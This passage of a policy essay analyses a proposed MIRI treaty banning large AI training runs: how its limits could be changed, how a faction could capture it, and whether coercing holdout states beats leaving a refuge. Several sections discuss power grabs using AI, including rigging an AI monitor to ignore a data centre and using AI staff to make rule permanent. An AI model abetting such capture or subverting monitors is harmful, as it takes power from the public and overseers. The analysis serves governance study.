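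Correcting most mistakes in the technical limits would not require an amendment. In the September text, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Director-General proposes changes to the limits and the 15-member Executive Council approves them. If the members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present can approve a change. Since ten members make a quorum, six could change the limits worldwide in a day. Under the November text, either the United States or China could veto a change.

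| Change | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to the limit | Director-General alone, for thirty days | Director-General alone, for thirty days |
| Keeping that change in force | Majority of the Council | American and Chinese approval |
| Permanently raising or lowering the limit | Director-General's proposal and a majority of the Council | Director-General's proposal, with no American or Chinese veto |
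| Exempting an activity, such as medical AI | Two thirds of the Council, and the Director-General must consider it safe | Director-General must consider it safe, with no American or Chinese veto |
| Refusing a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency can refuse or extend its review, and the member can appeal against delays | Either American or Chinese inspectors can refuse |
| Amending the main text | Any member can block it | The United States and China decide, and either can block it |

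Under both versions, lowering the limit is easier in practice than raising it, although on paper the Council can do either with equal ease. The Director-General may use the emergency power only when "inaction poses a security risk", which could easily justify a lower limit but hardly ever a higher one. An emergency cut lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which protects against an overcautious official, but the draft leaves open whether the Director-General could impose the same cut again once it lapsed.

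The Director-General also controls proposals much as WHO does in drug control. If a majority of the September Council wanted a higher limit and the Director-General refused to propose one, the clearest remedy would be to replace the Director-General, which takes two thirds of the votes. In November both powers would have to agree on a replacement.

Under the September rules, eight of the 15 Council members could raise the limit for everyone, but exempting medical AI alone would take ten. This is odd because a cautious Council would presumably prefer the exemption, since it could supervise a few medical projects closely and learn from them. The November text is more flexible, since an exemption needs no vote if neither power objects.

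But the November text also makes one kind of tightening very easy. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need both powers' approval, so either government could reduce the effective limit a hundredfold, without amending the agreement, by telling its inspectors to refuse every request, though neither could raise the limit that way.

The regime's officials would also find it easier to learn that a limit was too lax than that it was too strict. Under Article XIII, they can test models that members have lawfully trained and use the results to revise the limits. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP turned out to be alarmingly capable, they would know that the limit was too lax. They would have few comparable results from models above the limit, because training new ones would require an exemption. Exemptions for safety research or medicine could therefore provide some of the evidence that a refuge would,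 provided that officials published what they found.

Even if the Council deadlocked, a fixed limit would become laxer in effect whenever researchers found better training methods, so the rule might not stay too strict. The November text partly prevents this by allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, but smaller runs could still benefit from new methods. Under that text, a disagreement between Washington and Beijing could leave the regime too strict about large models and too lax about small ones.

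Ending the ban would be harder than adjusting it. Under the September text, a fundamental change to the treaty's purposes needs an amendment, which any member can block. The commentary says this is meant to resist short-term pressure to weaken the treaty, and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. But amending that treaty requires a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, so the draft is stricter. Bolivia's coca amendment failed under a rule much like the draft's.

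The November text removes that obstacle by letting the United States and China amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Other members can only submit recommendations, which the Council need not adopt. The two powers could end the ban quickly if both became convinced it was a mistake, but it would remain if China alone were unconvinced.

Scher and colleagues expect the ban to end. They suggest waiting until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. These conditions are reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe. But some of the evidence might have to come from models that the ban forbids, and the draft contains no procedure for deciding when the conditions have been met. MIRI was still presenting the November text in May 2026,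 and Scher and colleagues published it in conference proceedings that July.

A member that thought the limit too strict could not easily copy Bolivia. Neither version of the draft provides for reservations. Under general treaty law, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose, and an exemption for large training runs would probably be incompatible. Bolivia also kept its coca fields during its year outside the drug convention, whereas a state that left the MIRI agreement would lose its large chip clusters.

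## Whether capture by a faction would become permanent

Officials who discover that a limit is mistaken may want to fix it, but a faction that has captured the regime benefits from controlling it. Everyone else could therefore see what was wrong and still be unable to change it without taking power away from the faction. According to premise 3, they would do that mainly with help from abroad.

### How a faction could take control

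The simplest way for a faction to capture the regime is to win a majority on its governing council. Under the September 2025 version of the MIRI draft, a rich country could try to buy the votes of the Council's elected members. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 percent when that country took a rotating seat on the UN Security Council.

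A faction could also take over the inspectorate instead of the Council. The inspectorate would know where members keep their large chip clusters and what their leading researchers are working on. Corrupt inspectors could overlook an ally's forbidden project and report a rival's harmless one. Great powers have interfered with inspectorates before. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

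The American and Chinese vetoes in the November text guard against one great power dominating the rest, but the two countries could still capture the regime together. A faction might also seize one of the two governments and inherit its veto. The career advice group 80,000 Hours suggests in an article on long-lasting totalitarian rule that gaining control of a very powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarians to shape the long-term future.

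A faction would need the fewest conspirators if it controlled the AI systems that do the enforcing. The MIRI draft relies mainly on human inspectors, but a regime watching millions of chips would be tempted to automate the work. Whoever trained the monitoring AI could make it ignore one data centre. A faction that controlled the remote switches in chips could also shut down other members' data centres.

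### Caplan on governments without rivals

In a chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan, the economist whom Somin cites, argued that a captured world government could last a very long time. Totalitarian governments use terror on a huge scale to change how people think and behave. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such governments are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

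He doubts that misery brings totalitarian regimes down. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. The Nazis had no serious opposition at home, and only foreign armies removed them. In the communist countries, change came from successors who had lost faith in the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in practice, and Gorbachev began reforms that ran out of control.

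Caplan thinks these successors softened mainly because richer and freer countries existed. News of them leaked in, and senior officials could see them at first hand. A totalitarian government could keep its future leaders from seeing a better way of life by shutting out the world, as communist Albania did, but it would then have trouble borrowing new ideas. Eventually it would fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

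A world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have no other country to compare with their own and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, because none of them would make the others look bad.

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more, though he admits this is guesswork. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not decrease over that time, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. In a post on the economics website Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him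 too seriously.

Caplan's numbers are hard to reconcile with his statement in the same chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If a single world state would carry a 25 percent risk and the overall risk is 5 percent, the chance of a single world state can be at most about 20 percent. He may have meant a world government under which countries stayed separate in name.

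An AI regime would leave some 190 countries in place, which seems to put it closer to the 0.1 percent case. But Caplan expects treaties to grow. His example is an environmental treaty whose members use economic and other pressure to make holdouts join. To do its job, the treaty's agency would have to direct much of its members' domestic policy, and it could eventually turn into a political union. A regime that licensed chips, training runs and research might grow in the same way.

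In a 2008 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin makes a similar argument. He adds that no totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, but that most of the people a world government would rule have never lived in one. He still guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two is far below 50 percent, even if a world government exists.

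The history fits Caplan's account only partly. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within a month his heirs had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. They probably did this because they were afraid of the system they had inherited, not because they had just discovered that Western countries were richer. In 1956 Khrushchev told the Communist Party that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Senior officials under a captured world government would have the same reason to want less terror, even without a free country for comparison. But Stalin's heirs kept the party in power for almost four more decades.

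North Korea poses the opposite problem for Caplan. Power has passed from father to son twice there, despite a free and much richer South Korea next door. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, according to many reports, but has shown no sign of losing faith in the regime. Outside examples sometimes change a ruler's mind, but a country can go for generations without a reformer like Gorbachev.

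### How AI could keep an institution in power

Caplan's story depends on rulers dying and on successors changing their minds. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove both problems. (Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.) They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that it would make lock-in possible, meaning that some feature of the world could become very likely to last for a very long time. They say little about how likely anyone is to bring about lock-in.

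The argument begins with storing the institution's goals. A written constitution always leaves gaps, and the people who could have explained it die. An institution with AGI could keep an AI that had studied its founders' wishes in detail and ask it about new cases. Comparing digital copies can also correct errors. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. If copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster.

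The institution would then need staff who pursued those goals faithfully. Rulers now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or join a coup, but AGI could do all of their work. An AI's goals might drift as it learned about the world, so the institution could reset its AI staff often and test them in simulated crises. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and follow the majority. If even that seemed risky, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology so that its AI never faced an unfamiliar question. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of the argument than of the rest, partly because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal.

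An institution with stored goals and loyal staff could continue "until an external source stops them", but something might stop it fairly soon. To last the estimated millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, it would also need uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then find and suppress all challengers before they became dangerous, with the main exception being an alien civilisation.

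Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together matched a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world economy produces. But they report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 each decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, less than governments now spend on their armed forces. They also think that so much surveillance would be unnecessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

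Coercion of non-members would supply only part of this dominance. An embargo could prevent a mid-sized holdout from ever building AI that competed with the regime's, but a captor would have little reason to fear that country. The United States and China are the countries best able to overthrow a captured regime, and under the MIRI draft both would be members and keep their armies. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Powerful states would then have agreed to give the institution most of its dominance, and it would use coercion on the few that refused.

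### Entrenching power a little at a time

A faction would not need all of this on the day it took over. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

After ten such periods, the leaders would have ruled for 10,230 years. If they had a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, their chance of lasting through all ten would be about 35 percent. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, the chance would be about 81 percent. Real rulers have usually faced new risks, such as old age, a war or an invention. MacAskill replies that AGI could greatly reduce each of these. Leaders might live indefinitely, the pace of invention would eventually slow,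 and a world government would have no foreign enemies. The leaders might even be able to design later generations to approve of them, in which case they would not need a police state.

MacAskill also describes a kind of lock-in that doesn't require a dictator. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI would obey a treaty between them, and each could inspect the other's AI to verify this. The machines would then enforce the treaty for as long as they lasted. Nobody can yet inspect an AI well enough to do this. But if the United States and China enforced a limit on AI this way, they could make a mistaken limit permanent even if no faction took control.

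Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whom its AI will obey, and the obvious answer is the project's board. If the AI then improves itself very quickly, the board may soon control technology far ahead of everyone else's. It could automate the economy, build an army of machines, disarm other countries and sabotage their attempts to catch up. The board might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

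This note is work in progress on a line of research its author has stopped pursuing, and it depends on AI progress being extremely fast and concentrated in one project. Caplan doubted that this would happen. In a footnote to the 2008 chapter, he answered Nick Bostrom's suggestion that one country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest. He thought modern communications would let others copy the breakthrough before it could change world politics.

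Coercing non-members could greatly weaken Caplan's answer. A regime that embargoed chips and banned the sharing of research would be trying to prevent the copying he was counting on. According to the Forethought note, countries outside a leading project could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the project gave them access to its AI. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to threaten. The note proposes several safeguards, including an expiry date for the project's governing arrangements.

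### What a faction would gain from capturing a ban

Nearly all these routes to permanence run through advanced AI, which a ban regime would not have. The difference from a monopoly regime is large:

| What a faction needs | If it captures a ban regime | If it captures a monopoly regime |
|---|---|---|
| Goals stored without loss | Written rules, and today's AI to interpret them | Advanced AI that can apply the rules to new cases |
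| Loyal AI staff | Out of reach unless it breaks the ban | Possible if the project learns to control its AI |
| Uncontested dominance | Blocked by members' armies | Possible if the project's lead is large enough |

Scher and colleagues want a ban because they think today's training methods do not produce AI that anyone could trust with great power. If they are right, a faction that broke the ban to build an AI army would probably lose control of it. The faction would have to rely instead on human soldiers and officials, who could turn against it as others have turned against earlier rulers.

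But a faction that captured the inspectorate might believe that it could succeed where others would fail, because it could hide its own project while the regime went on destroying everyone else's. Under the November text, American and Chinese agencies would each check independently, so the faction would have to deceive at least one of them or control both.

The end of the ban could be more dangerous than any year during it. If researchers could reliably align AI by then, loyal AI staff would be possible for the first time, and non-members would have spent years, perhaps decades, without new chips. A faction that took over the regime then could gain nearly everything it could gain from capturing a monopoly. Scher and colleagues do say world leaders may want to address the concentration of power before they lift the ban.

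### When members turn on a captured regime

A faction without advanced AI would also have to keep the regime's members from rebelling. The Delian League is one of the clearest cases of a captured alliance. Athens and many other Greek cities formed it in 478 BC to fight Persia. Athens soon dominated the league, used force to keep cities from leaving, and in 454 moved the common treasury to Athens. In 416 Athens demanded the submission of Melos, an island that had tried to remain neutral. When the Melians refused, the Athenians besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

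Athens destroyed Melos but still lost its empire. It lost a huge expedition in Sicily in 413, and important allies began to revolt the next year. Sparta, which had never belonged to the league, helped the rebels, and Persia paid for much of the fleet that finally defeated Athens. This supports premise 3, because league members had rebelled before and failed when they had too little outside help. It also suggests that coercing one weak outsider matters little as long as strong ones remain.

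The communist alliance divided in a similar way after the Second World War. Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, and China did so around 1960. In both countries, the communist party had won power largely with its own army. Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, and Soviet tanks stopped it. Yugoslavia received American aid after its break, but China managed with very little outside help. A large member with a loyal army may therefore be able to escape a captured regime even without a refuge to support it.

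The United States and China are better placed to break away than Yugoslavia was. If officials from one of them captured the AI regime, the other could reject the regime's orders and build whatever AI it liked. That would free it from the faction but restart the race for superintelligence, and it might cause a war between nuclear powers. The threat of such a split might restrain a faction, or it might frighten members into tolerating one.

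Factions also quarrel internally, as Stalin's heirs did when they arrested and shot the police chief Lavrenty Beria in 1953. AGI might make such quarrels less common. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that leaders who disagreed could design AI to carry out a compromise and give it the power to enforce the deal. A faction that had captured a monopoly could do this long before one that had captured a ban.

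80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The calculation assumes that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to make their rule permanent would have only a 5 percent chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist. If coercion disarmed the rest of the world, 5 percent would be too low.

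### Thiel's warning and MIRI's reply

Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government. The investor Peter Thiel gave a religious version of this warning in lectures in 2025, saying that the Antichrist "will come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Thiel accused people such as Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky of arguing for world government in order to stop science. He also described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system" that already exists.

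Thiel published a fuller version with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things* in 2026. In this account, AI safety researchers and climate activists mean no harm, but the treaties they want would give a future tyrant the machinery to rule the world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere but objects that it ends the debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith if its supporters are serving the Antichrist. A Religion News Service commentary points out that Thiel profits from surveillance tools that could help an authoritarian government.

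Thiel's investments do not make his warning false, and Caplan reached much the same conclusion without relying on theology. But the warning is far too broad, because it would apply equally to the ozone treaty, which has not become a world government after almost 40 years. Whether an AI regime would be different depends on who controls its inspectors, its weapons and any advanced AI, and Thiel says little about these in his argument.

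Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could misuse parts of their agreement, because it centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they consider uncontrolled development much more dangerous. As things stand, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with minimal public oversight. If the AI obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would leave time to design better institutions first. Governments could limit abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining the regime's powers narrowly and making its work transparent.

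The figure of one to ten people is a guess, and those people might not keep control for long. According to the Forethought note, a government would probably take over a company that was becoming so powerful. But a single government would then control the technology, and the comparison favours a ban if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. It gives much less support to a monopoly regime, which would deliberately build the technology that makes permanent rule possible.

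The reply also gives MIRI a reason to coerce non-members. If a country stayed outside the ban and built a superintelligence that obeyed its government, its rulers would be the handful of individuals in control, and the ban's members would have no comparable AI to resist them with.

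## The argument that one exempt state is the greater danger

A refuge is worth having only if what happens inside it doesn't kill everyone else. A reckless king in Gibbon's Europe could ruin his own country and several of its neighbours, but a reckless government with a superintelligence could perhaps kill everyone on earth.

### Why a rule might need to cover every country

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard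 to make. If anyone could build one at home, a few people in every million probably would, and they would destroy hundreds of cities.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

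Some black balls would be dangerous even if everyone with access to them were sane. A weapon that guaranteed victory to whoever struck first would tempt ordinary governments to use it. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in this group, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing to a rival who accepts more risk. Other technologies might do harm through millions of small actions, as a much worse version of global warming would. A technology could also have a flaw that nobody noticed before using it. A global regime would offer little protection against that, since its members, unaware of the flaw, would all agree to go ahead.

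For some dangers, covering nearly every country would not be enough. Bostrom's example is a biological weapon that lets one malicious person start a pandemic and kill billions. Every state would then have to watch its residents closely enough to stop that person. A state might refuse because its constitution protects privacy, and it might otherwise be admirably governed. A dissident from a captured regime would probably find it an excellent place to live, but Bostrom compares it to a failed state that harbours pirates, except that it would endanger the whole world.

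Barnett borrowed the collar with cameras from this paper, which suggests that watching everyone might eventually cost about 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should do this. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other reasons that the paper barely discusses.

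He also accepts much of the case for refuges. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to govern. Even a surveillance system left switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism". But such a system would take years to build, and a new danger might emerge with only days of warning.

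### One project outside the coalition

MIRI applies this reasoning to superintelligence. A single incautious project in a non-member state could "nullify the caution and sacrifice" of every member. A partial ban might even make the outcome worse, because if only cautious countries slowed down, someone reckless would be more likely to build the first superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence.

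The number of holdouts matters as well. Suppose 20 governments could each build a superintelligence, all of them want to avoid a disaster, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its project is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. In effect, the most optimistic government decides for everyone. The calculation assumes that governments make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same experts, the chance would fall towards 5 percent.

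Companies in a holdout state would also have little incentive to be careful. MIRI argues that they could make enormous profits by working close to the point of danger but would not have to pay for the damage if a superintelligence killed everyone.

A holdout that controlled its superintelligence could be nearly as dangerous as one that lost control, because its government could impose permanent rule on everyone else. So people who fear lasting tyranny more than extinction may still want to stop the holdout.

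MIRI nevertheless says that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", since a country with few chips could not train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. If so, a country without large data centres could shelter journalists and fugitive researchers at little risk to anyone else, at least until better training methods reduced the number of chips needed. A holdout that can run large experiments is the dangerous one, but it is also the one that could show that the regime's limit was too strict.

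Coercing every holdout would still not remove the danger, because member states could run secret projects of their own. Scher and colleagues list these, along with projects outside the agreement, as threats that could defeat it.

### When Brazil sheltered the slave trade

In the first half of the nineteenth century, Brazil was the world's largest market for enslaved Africans. Britain had abolished its own slave trade in 1807 and wanted every other country to do the same. Leslie Bethell's essay *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)* describes how Brazil agreed to a ban in an 1826 treaty, in return for Britain's recognition of its independence. In 1831 Brazil passed a law against importing slaves, but officials soon gave up enforcing it. Slave traders illegally brought in more than 750,000 people between 1831 and 1850.

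British warships stopped some of the slave ships at sea and took them before joint British and Brazilian courts. When this arrangement broke down in the mid-1840s, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act of 1845, which let British courts try the captured ships without Brazil. The trade grew anyway and brought 60,000 people to Brazil in 1848. In 1850 Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, sent the navy into Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and a British warship exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. Brazil passed a new law that September and enforced it. Imports fell to 3,278 people in 1851 and to fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

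A country's freedom from outside rules can be a disaster for the people it mistreats. Brazil's exemption benefited slave traders and planters, while the Africans on the ships had no say in Brazil's policy and no way to leave. Preserving a refuge was therefore not a good enough reason for Britain to leave Brazil alone.

However, the case is weak evidence that force works. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) points out that naval pressure failed for decades, and argues that it worked in 1850 because Brazil by then had a government strong enough to enforce a ban. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, agrees with Bethell that British pressure was central, but gives more weight to Brazilian politicians. Other historians have stressed slaveholders' fears of revolt and yellow fever, and *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave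 trade to Brazil* (2010) describes a continuing debate.

About 5,000 British seamen died in the campaign, which by one estimate cost Britain an average of 2 percent of its national income each year. It also came close to failing. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, members of Parliament voted 232 to 154 in 1850 to continue the naval operations off Africa. Needell thinks that armed conflict would have followed if Brazil's Liberals had been in office that year.

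Britain's legal position was doubtful too. In 1817 a British judge had ruled that no government could free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states". The Aberdeen Act, reproduced in *Legislation on the slave trade*, therefore begins by citing the 1826 treaty. Brazil had promised to treat slave trading as piracy, so it was not completely outside the regime, although it had made the promise under pressure and denied that it gave Britain these powers.

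*The aftermath of abolition* (1970) records that Lord Aberdeen intended to repeal the Act once Brazil either signed an effective treaty or abolished the slave trade itself. Brazil abolished the trade and asked for repeal in 1850 and again in 1851, but Parliament kept the Act until 1869. In 1858, three years after the last known attempt to land slaves, Palmerston said that Brazil would behave only as long as Britain held the Act in reserve.

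Refuges also helped enslaved people. Slavery survived in Brazil until 1888, but Bethell's *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* describes how parts of the country with few slaves were becoming havens for fugitives and bases for abolitionists by about 1880. Haiti, which former slaves had made independent in 1804, was a larger refuge. The United States banned trade with it in 1806, but in 1816 Haiti sheltered and armed Simón Bolívar, who promised in return to free the slaves in the lands he liberated from Spain.

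Britain was right to oppose the slave trade in 1850. A century earlier it had been one of the largest slave-trading powers, and a worldwide regime that enforced the great powers' rules in 1750 would probably have protected the trade. The coalition enforcing an AI regime could likewise be right or wrong, and it might not know which.

### How large the danger is

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They report a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. This is evidence that many informed people are worried, but nobody has a track record of predicting superintelligence. The 10 percent figure is also the chance of disaster from advanced AI in general, so the extra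 danger from exempting one country must be smaller, and could be far smaller if that country has few chips.

Experts disagree even about past dangers. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate that nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely than not during the Cold War. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, thought the chance of such a war had always been very low.

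The early nuclear age is an uncomfortable precedent for supporters of coercion. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 warning to the House of Lords that cities would become heaps of rubble "unless the world will agree to find a way of abolishing war". For several years afterwards, he argued that the West should threaten war if necessary to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The United States did not follow this advice, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, whereas an invasion of the Soviet Union in 1948 would almost certainly have killed millions. Bostrom would reply that the world may have been lucky, and a single case cannot show whether it was.

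Coercion could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. An attack on a nuclear-armed holdout might start a nuclear war. A government that expected an attack within a year would have reason to finish its project in six months or hide it. MIRI accepts that if members doubted they could stop a holdout's project, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that researchers could map which inventions depend on which others and identify catastrophic technologies before anyone develops them. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research and might need much less surveillance. This would help a great deal if it worked, but MIRI wants a low limit on training because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

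### Weighing the two dangers

A simple model can show which of these disagreements matter most. It is an illustration, and all its inputs are invented.

Let r be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if a refuge exists, and s the yearly chance if the coalition coerces every state. Let c be the yearly chance that a faction captures the regime, and p the share of captures that people undo from inside. The model counts both a catastrophe and a capture that nobody undoes as irreversible losses. It assumes that a refuge makes every capture reversible.

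With a refuge, the yearly chance of irreversible loss is then r. Under coercion it is about c(1 − p) + s, so coercion is safer when

c(1 − p) + s < r.

Suppose r is 0.2 percent, for example because each year there is a 2 percent chance that a refuge builds a superintelligence and a 10 percent chance that the result is catastrophic. Suppose coercion cuts this risk by nine tenths, so s is 0.02 percent. If the yearly chance of loss is x, the chance of at least one loss in a century is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰. With a refuge, that is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

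| | Yearly chance of irreversible loss | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge | 0.2% | 18% |
| Coercion, c = 0.1%, p = 0 | 0.1% + 0.02% = 0.12% | 11% |
| Coercion, c = 0.5%, p = 0 | 0.5% + 0.02% = 0.52% | 41% |
| Coercion, c = 0.5%, p = 0.8 | 0.5% × 0.2 + 0.02% = 0.12% | 11% |

Coercion prevents nine out of ten catastrophes in all these cases, but it more than doubles the total risk when captures are fairly common and nobody can undo them. If no captures can be undone (p = 0), coercion is safer only if c is below 0.18 percent, or about one capture every 550 years. If factions capture the regime once every 200 years on average, people inside it would have to undo at least 64 percent of those captures for coercion to be safer.

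The result depends heavily on how likely a superintelligence is to be catastrophic. The next table varies that probability and keeps the yearly chance that someone builds a superintelligence at 2 percent with a refuge and 0.2 percent under coercion. It again assumes that nobody undoes a capture from inside.

| Chance of catastrophe if someone builds a superintelligence | Refuge | Coercion, c = 0.1% | Coercion, c = 0.5% |
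|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 18% | 11% | 41% |
| 100% | 87% | 26% | 50% |

A person who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should therefore accept a large risk of capture to stop a holdout. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should not, even if the two agree about everything else, including the value of refuges.

The assumption that a refuge makes every capture reversible is far too generous, since neither Cuba nor North Korea could do much to overthrow a captured regime. If people undo only a share q of captures when a refuge exists, the condition becomes

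c(q − p) < r − s.

The result depends on how many more captures people undo because the refuge exists. With c at 0.5 percent, q at 0.5 and p at 0.2, the century total is 36 percent with a refuge and 34 percent under coercion, so the refuge no longer has an advantage.

Another weakness is the assumption that c is the same with and without a refuge. Rulers who fear that people will leave may behave better, and a regime with the power to coerce every country is a more attractive target for a faction. Either effect would raise c under coercion. The kind of regime also matters, because a faction could use a monopoly regime's advanced AI to make its own rule permanent.

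The figure for s should include any war that coercion causes. If attacks on holdouts added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, the figure in the second row of the first table would rise from 11 percent to 20 percent, slightly worse than leaving the refuge alone. But most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so counting them all as irreversible is too pessimistic.

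The model also treats capture and catastrophe as unrelated. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, in which case a capture would raise s. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. Real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, left an Egyptian prison more radical than he entered, but Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in a democracy.

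Yearly risks are unlikely to stay constant for a century either. Suppose r is 0.1 percent for the first 50 years and 0.3 percent for the next 50, as better training methods make superintelligence easier to build. The refuge's total is still 18 percent. If c is 0.15 percent and p is zero, coercion from the start gives 16 percent, but waiting 50 years and then coercing gives 13 percent. The lower figure assumes the coalition would notice the change and could act at once. Bostrom doubts that governments could do this, since they have failed to remove the threat of nuclear war after decades of trying. MIRI expects enforcement to become harder the longer the coalition waits.

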